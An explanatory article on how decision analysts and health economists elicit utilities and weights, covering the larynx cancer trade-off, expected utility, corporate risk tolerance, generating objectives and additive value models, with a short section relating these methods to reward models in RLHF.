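# Measuring what people value: lessons for AI training from decision analysis and health economics

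## What is utility elicitation and where did it come from?

Utility elicitation means asking people structured questions to obtain numbers that represent how much they value outcomes. Since the 1960s, decision analysts have modelled business and government decisions in terms of the options, the probabilities involved and the decision maker's values. They mostly question executives and officials, while health economists question patients and the general public. The numbers are then used to rank options, such as designs for a power line or treatments for a cancer.

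In the 1970s, an electricity company had to choose the conductor size for a high-voltage transmission line it was planning in the lower peninsula of Michigan. According to *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis* (Dyer and Smith, 2021), the analysts compared the designs on three estimates of cost and one measure of noise. Engineers can calculate all four for every design, but if the quieter line also costs more, someone still has to decide how much money a given reduction in noise is worth.

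The hospital case concerns cancer of the larynx that has immobilised the vocal cords but not spread to adjacent structures. Around 1980, about 60 per cent of patients whose larynx was removed could expect to live at least three years, but without normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40 per cent of patients lived that long. In *Speech and Survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 executives, about length of life and the loss of their voice. On survival alone, everyone should have the operation, but when the researchers took the volunteers' preferences into account, about 20 per cent would choose radiation.

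In a letter to the journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of these volunteers had the disease, and that people who do have it may feel differently. A later study, *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, did ask patients, and 20 per cent of them would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. The match with the first figure may be partly luck, since the two studies asked different questions. But 46 per cent of the health professionals in the later study believed their patients would make that trade. So professionals can misjudge what their patients value, which is a good part of the case for asking patients directly.

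Better medicine has since removed most of the trade-off that elicitation measured. Forastiere (2003) describes a trial in which chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy preserved the larynx in 64 per cent of patients. Two-year survival was 68 per cent, the same as with surgery followed by radiotherapy.

### Lotteries, indifference and expected utility

In this field, a lottery is any prospect with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability, so both treatments for the larynx are lotteries. A person is indifferent between two prospects when neither seems better to them. Most elicitation consists of changing one number in a question until the person is indifferent.

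A simplified version of the cancer case shows the arithmetic. The analyst assigns a utility of 1 to life with a normal voice and 0 to death. To find the utility of life without normal speech, the analyst offers the patient a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery with probability p of life with a normal voice and probability 1 − p of death, then varies p until the patient is indifferent. Health economists call this question the standard gamble. If the patient is indifferent at p = 0.8, life without normal speech has the same utility as the lottery, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

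Expected utility is the rule that a risky option is worth the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. For this patient surgery is worth 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, and radiation, at the middle of its survival range, is worth 0.35 × 1 = 0.35. Surgery wins. A second patient who is indifferent at p = 0.5 gets only 0.30 from surgery and does better with radiation. The treatments tie when life without normal speech has a utility of about 0.58, and as the survival rate under radiation moves from 30 to 40 per cent, the tie moves from 0.50 to 0.67. For patients inside that band the right treatment depends on the medical estimate as well as on their values. (The calculation treats death at any time within three years as a single outcome and ignores everything afterwards, which a real analysis would not do.)

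The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification for averaging utilities, rather than applying some other rule, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They assumed that a person can compare any two lotteries and ranks them consistently, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also assumed that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. Finally, if the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The mixing condition has always been the contested one, and the French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953 with a pair of choices in which many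 sensible people violate it.

The theorem fixes the utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, so two valid scales can differ the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the example, the analyst could score death at 20 and life with a normal voice at 120. For the first patient, life without normal speech would then score 100, surgery 68 and radiation 55, and the ranking would not change. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another on such a scale. Ratios of differences do have a meaning. The step from death to life without normal speech is 0.8 of the step from death to life with it, whichever zero and unit the analyst chooses. A score of 0.8 does not represent the same amount of value for two different patients unless the analyst adds an assumption that it does.

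### Value functions and utility functions

A value function ranks outcomes that are certain, and a utility function also has to rank lotteries correctly. Suppose a company prefers more profit to less. Scoring a profit of x million dollars as x or as the square root of x ranks certain profits the same way, so either works as a value function. Suppose the company must then choose between 40 million dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 million or nothing. If its utility is x, the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the certain sum has 40, so the company should gamble. With the square root, those figures become 5 and about 6.3, so it should take the certain sum. The analyst can find out which function fits only by asking questions about risk, such as what certain amount would be exactly as good as the gamble (its certainty equivalent).

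The distinction matters in practice because value functions are easier to obtain. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a study of a small school district that had to divide its budget between English, science, mathematics and social studies. The researcher questioned nine people, including the principal, the superintendent and the five members of the school committee, about the percentage of pupils who reached grade level in each subject, and built a value function from their answers. Keeney warns that such a function is not necessarily right for decisions under uncertainty, though it helps considerably in constructing a utility function. An intermediate kind, the measurable value function, represents how large the differences between outcomes are but still leaves out risk. Dyer and Smith mention its use in selecting a set of solar energy experiments for the US Department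 of Energy.

### Describing choices and prescribing them

Expected utility can be used to describe how people choose or to advise them on how they should choose. Evidence against the description does not necessarily count against the advice, just as people's mistakes in long division do not count against the rules of arithmetic. Dyer and Smith follow an earlier classification that divides work on decisions into three kinds. Normative work studies what rational choice requires. Descriptive work studies what people do without help, and its best-known product is prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Prescriptive work, which includes decision analysis, is meant to help people get closer to the normative standard given their limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate.

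Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, recalls that in the mid-1970s economists could count the theory of choice under uncertainty as a success. By the late 1980s, researchers disputed how well the theory described people's choices, and some theorists wanted to change its prescriptive rules to fit observed behaviour more closely. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, opposed such compromises in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988), arguing that the distinction between normative and descriptive views is central to the field. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* takes the problem more seriously and considers what use the method is if decision makers are not rational. It proposes building a base-case model that represents everyone's concerns, including those of people who reject its results, and then exploring how the disagreements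 affect the outcome.

Elicitation makes it hard to keep description and prescription separate, however. An analyst who infers a utility of 0.8 from a patient's answer to a question about a lottery assumes that the patient answered as expected utility theory prescribes. If the patient treats probabilities in some other way, the 0.8 reflects that habit as well as how much the patient values having a voice. The theory's failure to describe the patient's answer then affects any prescription based on that number.

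### From Bernoulli to the clinic

Smith and von Winterfeldt, in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the normative foundations of decision analysis back at least to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that a gamble should be judged by the utility of the money rather than the amount. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the modern axioms for lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), extended the approach to situations where the probabilities are not known, so a person's degrees of belief also have to come from judgement. In 1957 Allais, a critic of the axioms, published a study of prospecting for metals in the Sahara that Dyer and Smith consider perhaps the first practical, large-scale use of decision analysis.

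Howard Raiffa, a mathematician who moved to Harvard in 1957, recalls in his memoir *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002) that even friendly statisticians doubted that real experts would give judgemental information at all. With his colleague Robert Schlaifer and some students, he collected probabilities, largely from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily, but their answers were often inaccurate. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it about a third of the time. Raiffa's group learned to ask each question in more than one way, expect the answers to conflict, and use the conflict to make the expert think harder. To the complaint that it was wrong to build so much logic on such poor data, Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Raiffa's group was asking about probabilities,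 but the same attitude carried over to questions about values.

Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the name "decision analysis" to 1963. According to Raiffa, Howard's paper "Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory" (1966) was the first published work to use it. Howard created the Decision Analysis Group at SRI International, a research organisation in California, in the same year (INFORMS, *Brief Biography*). Raiffa had arrived at the name independently and had been teaching a course under it since 1964. He later thought that his 1968 textbook had "completely missed the boat" by neglecting the non-mathematical start of an analysis, when the analyst identifies the problem, the objectives and the alternatives. Howard and Matheson likewise complain that people confuse decision analysis with decision trees, when most of the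 effort goes into formulating the problem and interpreting the results. They also admit that corporate strategy cases are disguised and underrepresented in their collection because they are proprietary, so the published applications are not a representative sample of how the method is used.

Work on decisions with several objectives began in the summer of 1964, which Raiffa spent at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found that RAND's reports often neglected competing objectives and so optimised the wrong thing. He and his doctoral student Ralph Keeney developed what became multiattribute utility theory, which they set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). According to the publisher's abstract, a confused decision maker can "systematically probe his true feelings". This assumes that these feelings exist before the probing starts, which psychologists later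 disputed.

An early trial of the theory took place at the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. In *Illustrated Procedure for Assessing Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1972) set out the questions he had asked the nurse who ordered whole blood for the hospital's blood bank. Ordering too little left doctors short, while ordering too much meant that blood passed its legal lifetime, then 21 days in most American hospitals. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, yet the questioning went smoothly, and Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about consequences matters more than a quantitative education. He called quantifying preferences the weakest link in decision analysis, whose other three steps are structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties and evaluating the alternatives.

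Doctors had taken an interest early. Raiffa remembers the physician William Schwartz touring the wards in the mid-1960s with a hand calculator and half a dozen students, practically drawing decision trees at the bedside. In the 1970s, researchers began questioning people systematically. One researcher whose work Keeney summarises obtained utility functions for cost, speech, hearing and appearance from 89 clinicians and 30 parents of children with cleft lip and palate, and found little difference between the two groups. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered better five-year survival but carried a risk of death during the operation, and the patients were so averse to that risk that radiotherapy looked like the better plan for several of them. Pauker and McNeil (1981) wrote that life expectancy and five-year survival don't account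 for what patients prefer. The issue of *Operations Research* that published *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (1980) also included an annotated bibliography of applications to health care. Meanwhile, health economists were adapting the standard gamble and the time trade-off, a related question about years of life, to score states of health for public decisions.

### Human judgements in AI training

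Developers of AI models now collect human judgements on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook (2026) and a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), both titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same basic procedure. Annotators, people paid to judge a model's outputs, see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score r, so that the scores fit the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula: P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])), so only the difference between two scores matters, and the zero is as arbitrary as that of a utility scale. The unit, however, depends on how predictable the choices are, because a lead of one point means that annotators should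 pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers train the model that people will use to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a latent utility, although annotators choose between answers and never between lotteries. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and AI models supply some of the comparisons in place of people. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not publicly known.

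## How do analysts measure a company's attitude to risk?

A company that wants to choose investments by expected utility needs a utility function for money. An analyst gets one by asking the company's decision-makers which sure sums they would accept instead of particular gambles.

### A six-question interview

In "Risk Preference", a lesson in his collection with Matheson, Howard works through such an interview with an imaginary person. The analyst gives $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, then asks six questions.

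| The gamble | The person's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $100 or $0 | As good as a sure $25 | u($25) = 0.5 |
| Even chance of $25 or $0 | As good as a sure $10 | u($10) = 0.25 |
| Even chance of $100 or $25 | As good as a sure $40 | u($40) = 0.75 |
| Even chance of winning $100 or losing some amount | Just acceptable if the loss is $30 | u(−$30) = −1 |
| Even chance of some prize or $0 | As good as a sure $100 if the prize is $400 | u($400) = 2 |
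| Some chance of $100, otherwise $0 | As good as a sure $40 if the chance is 0.8 | u($40) = 0.8 |

The first gamble is worth $50 on average, so a person who would swap it for $25 is averse to risk. The next two answers fill in the curve between $0 and $100, and the fourth and fifth extend it in both directions.

The last question is a consistency check, and the person fails it because their answers give $40 two different utilities. The answers imply that a 75 per cent chance of $100 is as good as an 80 per cent chance, which nobody would intend. Howard thought it would be a miracle if anyone answered a long series of such questions without this kind of inconsistency. It may arise partly because the check asks for a probability instead of a sum of money, and *Decision Analysis in Management Science* notes that the two versions tend to give different utilities. The usual remedy is to show people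 the conflict and let them decide which answer to change. In a 1960 study, one oil operator who reviewed his own curve in this way removed most of the discrepancies.

### Exponential utility and risk tolerance

Analysts often replace the hand-drawn curve with a formula, the exponential utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R). They then only need to find R, the risk tolerance, which is an amount of money. As R increases, a gamble's certainty equivalent gets closer to its expected value.

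Howard derives the exponential form from the single assumption that adding the same sum to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by that sum. Someone who values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25 must value an even chance of $200 or $100 at $125. Only straight-line and exponential utility curves have this property. It is convenient for a company because the value of a project does not depend on how rich the company already is, and the certainty equivalents of independent projects can be added up.

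But people often become bolder as they get richer, and the imaginary interviewee is an example. An exponential curve that fits the first answer has an R of about $41. Under that curve, an even chance of $400 or nothing is worth about $28, but the interviewee said $100. An analyst who fits a curve to a few answers therefore has to test it on new gambles, and should trust it only over the range of stakes that the questions covered.

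The usual way to find R is to ask for the largest amount at which the decision maker would still accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R. An executive who would risk $50 million to win $100 million, but would go no higher in the same proportion, has a risk tolerance of about $100 million. (Under the formula the acceptable loss is 0.49 of R, so half is close enough.)

Suppose a company can invest in a project with an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $40 million. The expected value is $30 million. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalent is −R × ln[0.5 × exp(−100/R) + 0.5 × exp(40/R)], with R in millions. For a cautious company with an R of 100, the two exponentials are 0.368 and 1.492, their average is 0.930, and the certainty equivalent is about $7.3 million. For a bolder company with an R of 1,000, it is about $27.6 million. The certainty equivalent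 can be approximated as the expected value minus the variance divided by 2R. This approximation is exact when the outcomes follow a normal distribution. Here it gives $27.6 million for the bolder company but $5.5 million for the cautious one, so it works best when the stakes are small compared with R.

The project is worth taking if R is above about $71 million. A company with an R of $50 million should turn it down, since the project's certainty equivalent for that company is a loss of about $8 million. But if the company shared the project equally with a partner, its half would be worth about $3.6 million.

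### Thirty-six executives and one policy

In the 1960s Carl Spetzler tried to establish a single utility function for a large industrial company. He disguised the company as "Gamma Industrial" in his 1968 paper, which Howard and Matheson reprint. It had sales of about $2 billion a year and a capital budget of about $90 million. Spetzler interviewed 36 executives, including the president, the vice presidents and 15 line managers who reported to them. Each considered 40 hypothetical investments, half costing $3 million and half $50 million.

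Each investment could succeed or fail. In one of them, success was worth $5 million and failure cost $3 million, with future money discounted to its value today. Spetzler asked each executive whether they would recommend investing if the chance of success were 75 per cent, then lowered the chance until the executive could not decide. To make the probabilities easier to picture, he used a disc with a green sector whose share of the area equalled the chance of success, and asked the executives to imagine spinning the disc and throwing a dart at it.

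The executives' answers varied widely. One $50 million investment would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so on average it breaks even when the chance of success is about 45 per cent. The most cautious answer was 95 per cent. On the $3 million investments, the average gap between an executive's answer and the group's mean was 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the question. On the $50 million investments it was 12 to 17 points, so the executives disagreed more about the larger investments. Some who thought of themselves as risk takers learned that most of their colleagues were willing to take more risk.

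These people had been making decisions together for years. Spetzler had asked them what the company's policy ought to be, but there was no stated policy to go by, so each of them had to supply one. They were also inconsistent with themselves, for reasons that Spetzler noticed during the interviews:

- Many were unsure of themselves at first, and some later called their first few answers worthless.
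- After a question about very large gains and losses, smaller risks bothered them less.
- Some began to reason as if the company would make all of these investments, so that good and bad luck would average out.
- Most could not state a probability more precisely than to within 2.5 percentage points either way.

Spetzler then fitted a logarithmic curve to each executive's answers. This kind of curve allows a company to become more willing to take risks as its prospects improve. He showed the executives what their answers would have been if they had followed the curve exactly. Some were dissatisfied, particularly with the answers for small gains and losses, so he revised the formula twice. Everyone he asked about the final version preferred the fitted answers to their own. Their approval is some evidence that the formula suited them, because they had been willing to reject the earlier versions.

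He saw two benefits in a company-wide policy. Without one, departments apply different standards, and managers probably drop many risky projects before top management hears of them. A policy also lets staff work out a certainty equivalent for any project in the way the top executives would want. He added that a policy would not help much if the company kept penalising managers for sensible risks that turned out badly.

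Two earlier researchers had averaged the answers of managers in one company and called the result the corporate attitude. Spetzler objected that they never checked whether the managers would accept the average as a compromise, and he put the question to top management instead. Seven top executives answered a shorter set of questions about investments of $300,000 and $5 million. One was risk-neutral, meaning he valued every gamble at its expected value, and he volunteered to defend this position at a meeting. He argued that the company could get practically unlimited funds at 10 per cent, that an average return of 10 per cent was satisfactory, that the company made enough investments for luck to even out, and that its probability estimates were accurate. The others largely accepted his argument for the small investments but not for the large ones, of which the company approved only about five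 a year. After two hours the meeting ended without agreement on a policy.

At a second meeting, five months later, the executives chose risk neutrality for small investments and one executive's curve for large ones. They adopted both only as a trial and put off telling middle management. The trial projects were still unfinished when Spetzler published.

The agreed policy allowed more risk than the average of the individual answers at both levels. Spetzler pointed to experiments in social psychology in which groups also took more risk than their members did on average. If groups generally do this, a company's measured risk tolerance depends partly on whether the analyst averages the executives' answers or has the executives discuss the question and agree on a policy.

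### Rules of thumb and the shareholders' objection

Howard later offered a shortcut in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise*, estimating a company's risk tolerance from its accounts as about 6 per cent of annual sales, one and a quarter times net income, or one-sixth of equity (the book value of the owners' stake). Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, traces these ratios to only three oil and chemical companies, which Howard assessed in the mid-1970s. Their risk tolerances were $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, and their equity was $1 billion, $6.5 billion and $12 billion respectively.

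At the time, the stock market valued these companies at somewhat less than their book equity, so one-fifth of market value gave much the same answer, and associates of Howard suggested it as an alternative. The two rules have since diverged. For ExxonMobil in 2005, Bickel calculates a risk tolerance of $18.5 billion from book equity and $70.4 billion from market value. A third rule, one-quarter of the annual exploration budget, gives $241 million, although its inventors meant it for an exploration unit, not a whole oil company. At ten times the stakes, the gamble from the earlier example offers an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $400 million. Under the book-equity rule, this gamble would be worth about $287 million to ExxonMobil, but under the exploration rule, the company should pay up to $234 million to get out of it.

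Financial economists have a more basic objection, that a company owned by many shareholders should hardly be cautious at all. Someone who holds small stakes in a hundred companies barely notices when one of them drills a dry well. Such shareholders want the company to judge risks of this kind by expected value, and managers who turn down good gambles cost them money. (This doesn't apply to risks that hit most companies at once, such as a recession, but in standard finance theory the discount rate already allows for those.) Spetzler answered that risk policy is the responsibility of top management and only indirectly reflects what shareholders want. That doesn't explain why shareholders should accept a cautious policy.

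Bickel looked for reasons why companies might be cautious about risk. The threat of bankruptcy can drive away customers and suppliers, and a company that runs short of cash may have to raise money on bad terms. For large companies, he found that these two costs justify very little caution. The third reason is that managers cannot spread their own risk, because they have one employer and often own much of its stock. Shareholders want managers to have a stake in the results, and managers want compensation for the risk that comes with it. In Bickel's model, the company's risk tolerance is then the manager's own risk tolerance divided by the manager's share of the results. One study of American chief executives found that they typically gained or lost $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. If a chief executive with that share had a personal risk tolerance of $5 million, the company's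 would be about $1.5 billion.

This gives some support to the rule of one-fifth of market value, but little to the rule of one-sixth of book equity. Bickel thinks the market-value rule is probably on the cautious side. He also cites James Smith (2004), who concluded that large corporations should be essentially risk-neutral except towards their very largest risks. The objection is much weaker for a family firm whose owners have most of their wealth in it.

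### How common is it?

The published record does not seem to support Howard's closing prediction that it was only a matter of time until all organisations had an explicit policy on risk. In *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001*, Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner (2002) found 86 articles in 16 journals that described applications of decision analysis. Only 28 discussed utility functions, value functions or trade-offs in any depth, and most of those were about weighing several objectives against each other rather than risk.

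Phillips Petroleum is the clearest case of a company applying its own risk tolerance. One of its exploration divisions used software with an exponential utility function to rank drilling projects and decide how large a share of each to take. Several other oil companies used the same software. Since companies keep much of this work confidential, the survey cannot show how often analysts assess risk tolerance in private.

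Analysts often don't need a precise risk tolerance. Howard recommended varying it to see whether the best option changes, and reported that the best option often stays the same across a range wide enough to include everyone involved. In the example of the $100 million gain and the $40 million loss, executives with different risk tolerances would all approve the project as long as each tolerance is above $71 million. McNamee and Celona (2008) say in *Decision Analysis for the Professional* that many analyses end before anyone needs a decision tree, let alone a utility function.

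## How are several objectives combined into one score?

The electricity company in Michigan had to weigh cost against noise. In decisions like this, the analyst helps the client list the objectives, chooses a formula for combining them, and sets the weights.

### Listing the objectives

An objective is something the client wants from the decision, such as lower cost or less noise. Fundamental objectives matter in themselves, while means objectives matter only because they help achieve something else. The analyst tells them apart by asking why each one is important. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of education. Some people want to learn more only because it may raise their salary, while others enjoy knowing the subject, so learning can be a means objective for one person and a fundamental objective for another. Only fundamental objectives should go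 into the score. If someone who studies purely for the money rated courses on both knowledge and salary, salary would count twice. Means objectives are still useful for thinking up new options.

Bond and colleagues tested whether people who know a subject can list their own objectives. They asked 84 MBA students at a charity event to imagine choosing a business school and write down every objective that mattered to them. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28, marked which of these they had already written down in some form, and ranked their top ten.

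The 62 students who correctly filled in the forms ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the list. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10 per cent had missed their most important one.

Ticking an objective on a list is easier than thinking of it, so a long master list could exaggerate how many objectives people miss. Two further studies make this a less likely explanation. In one, 63 executive MBA students ranked their top objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent had missed the objective they ranked as most important. In the other, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still produced only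 6.8 objectives and missed 7.9 relevant ones. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for their own. They rated a decoy the researchers had added at only 2.9, so they were not approving everything they saw.

Keeney had met the same problem as a consultant. In 1995 he began working with Seagate Software, which its parent, a disc-drive maker, had assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking what they wanted for customers, shareholders, society and themselves, and then sent them their lists to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 (36 per cent), and only one named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This agreement is weaker evidence than the students'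 ticks, because an executive can go along with a colleague's goal without sharing it. But it suggests that an analyst who interviews only the chief executive will miss many of the company's objectives.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney then looked for prompts that help people generate objectives (*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, 2010). In their largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six instructions.

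| Instruction | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Add more, since research shows that people usually list fewer than half | 2.77 |
| The same message, with a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
| The same message, with a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The same message, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The same message, with four categories to think about | 3.56 |

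Asking students to check their work had almost no effect, because most of them believed they had finished. Telling them they had not finished made a large difference, and setting a demanding target helped further. The students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, so the targets did not just produce padding.

Showing people examples can make them miss more objectives. In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before listing their own missed 10.8 relevant ones, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, which may have kept the students thinking about that subject. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, see the finding that people forget half their objectives as support for the generic checklists that many analysts use. The experiment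 with examples suggests introducing the checklist late in the process, and Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list first and then try to double it. A model cannot include an objective that nobody mentioned, but Bond and colleagues have not shown that longer lists lead to better decisions.

### Adding up the ratings

Analysts usually arrange the objectives in a value tree, with broad aims such as "benefits" at the top and specific ones below, and rate every option on the specific ones. Training slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, describe the additive value model as the most common way to combine the ratings:

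v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is the rating of option a on the first objective, w₁ is the weight of that objective, and the weights add up to 1. (Weighted rubrics for judging the output of AI models have the same form.)

Morton and Fasolo illustrate the model with a choice among five flats in London. On each objective, the best flat scores 100 and the worst scores 0. The totals below use the rounded weights in the column headings.

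| Flat | Space (0.19) | Closeness to work (0.32) | Character (0.11) | Cost (0.38) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| 2 | 65 | 70 | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 55 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| 5 | 65 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 54 |

Flat 2 has the highest score, although other flats are better on cost, closeness and space. In an additive model, strength on one objective can always make up for weakness on another. People who choose without help often avoid such trade-offs, for example by choosing the option that is best on whatever matters most to them. Someone who put cost first would then choose flat 4.

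Adding up the ratings is valid only if the objectives do not interact. The formal condition, mutual preferential independence, is that how a person trades some objectives off against each other does not depend on the levels of the others. (With only two objectives, the model needs a further condition.) Independence is a condition on preferences, so it can hold even if larger flats usually cost more. But suppose a buyer would work from home in a large flat and commute from a small one. Closeness to work is then worth more to this buyer when the flat is small, and no fixed weight can represent that.

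An interaction between objectives is often a sign that some of them are means to another objective. For example, closeness to the office and closeness to a station interact because being near a station makes the distance to the office less important. Both are means to a short journey, so the analyst can replace them with minutes of travel and continue to add up the scores for each objective.

The condition is stricter when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person can choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the best level on both objectives or the worst level on both. The second always gives the best level on one objective and the worst on the other, with an even chance of which objective does well. Each objective has an even chance of its best level in both gambles, so an additive utility function has to value the two gambles equally. It can't represent someone who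 prefers the second gamble because they dread failing on both objectives.

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* provides a multiplicative form for such cases. With two objectives it is:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂, where k₁ + k₂ + k₁₂ = 1

The number k₁ is the utility of having the first objective at its best level and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. For more than two objectives, the formula is 1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ), where the single number K sets the strength of all the interactions. This form still requires that a person's attitude to gambles on some objectives does not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

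If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, then k₁₂ is −0.4. The gamble on both or neither has an expected utility of 0.5, and the gamble that guarantees one success has 0.7, so this person prefers the guaranteed success and treats the objectives as substitutes. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, then k₁₂ is 0.4. The expected utility of the gamble that guarantees one success falls to 0.3, so the person prefers the gamble on both or neither. Length of life and quality of health are an extreme case of this second pattern, since good health is worth nothing to someone with no time left to live.

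### What a weight means

Suppose a client is comparing construction projects on cost and delay. The cheapest and most expensive projects differ by $10 million, and the fastest and slowest differ by 12 months. The analyst can set the weights in three ways.

With direct rating, the analyst asks how important cost is compared with delay. With swing weighting, the client imagines a project that is both the most expensive and the slowest, and says whether they would rather move cost or delay to its best level. If the client picks cost, the analyst gives that swing 100 points. If the swing in delay is worth two-thirds as much, it gets 67 points, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for delay. With a trade-off question, the client says how much more they would pay to finish 12 months earlier. An answer of $6.7 million is two-thirds of the cost range, so it gives the same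 weights.

These weights imply a price for time. If the ratings are linear, $1 million is worth 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06 and a month is worth 0.4 ÷ 12 = 0.033, so a month is worth $0.56 million. Now suppose the most expensive projects drop out and the remaining costs range over only $2 million. If the client keeps the weight of cost at 0.6 because cost is "more important", $1 million becomes worth 0.3 and a month is worth only $0.11 million, a fifth of its earlier value, although the client's preferences have not changed. To keep a month at $0.56 million, the weight of cost must fall to 0.23 and the weight of delay must rise to 0.77.

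Asking whether 0.6 is the right weight for cost makes sense only if the range of costs is known. Morton and Fasolo consider questions about how important an objective is in general meaningless and refuse to answer them, though they admit they are baffled that other people answer them easily.

### Do people take the range into account?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, explicitly told students to take ranges into account. Twenty students weighted six features of apartments and six of sites for a gas plant. The researchers then changed the range of one feature in each problem and asked for new weights. Of the 40 answers, one was correct, and in about half the students changed the weight in the wrong direction or not at all. A second experiment used only two features of cars and doubled the range of one, fuel economy. Its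 weight should have gone up from 0.67 to 0.8, but 24 of 34 students saw no need to change it. The researchers suspected that people who judge importance already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise it because of the few options in front of them.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared all three methods in two experiments. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports the results on an index from 0 (people did not adjust their weights to the range) to 1 (they adjusted them fully). Direct rating scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people notice the range when the question makes them compare a change in one objective with a change in another.

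Trade-off questions gave the most important objective more weight than the other two methods did. This is a fault, so their slightly better score does not make them the best method overall. Swing weighting is a reasonable default, but analysts should still expect people to adjust too little when using it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two methods and also found that people adjusted too little with both.

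How much harm this does depends on the options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the best option under the students' weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. A total of several weighted ratings changes little when one weight is somewhat wrong, which is also why equal weights often do well.

The danger is greatest when the options are nearly equal on an objective that people consider very important. In Monat's example, a buyer is choosing between cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car wins easily, although it is worst or tied for worst on each of the other three objectives. Without meaning to, the buyer has valued the improvement from the worst performance to the best at about $29. Even when the weights are adjusted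 to 0.62 on the index, Fischer's result for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 points to 4.94.

Monat concludes that analysts should stop fitting weights to the range of the available options. Instead, they should ask the buyer for an excellent price and a terrible price, drawn from experience, rate the cars between those two points, and use ordinary importance weights. In a trial with 42 graduate students and staff, this method ranked the most sensible car first for every participant. Two-thirds preferred it to swing weighting, and many found it more intuitive.

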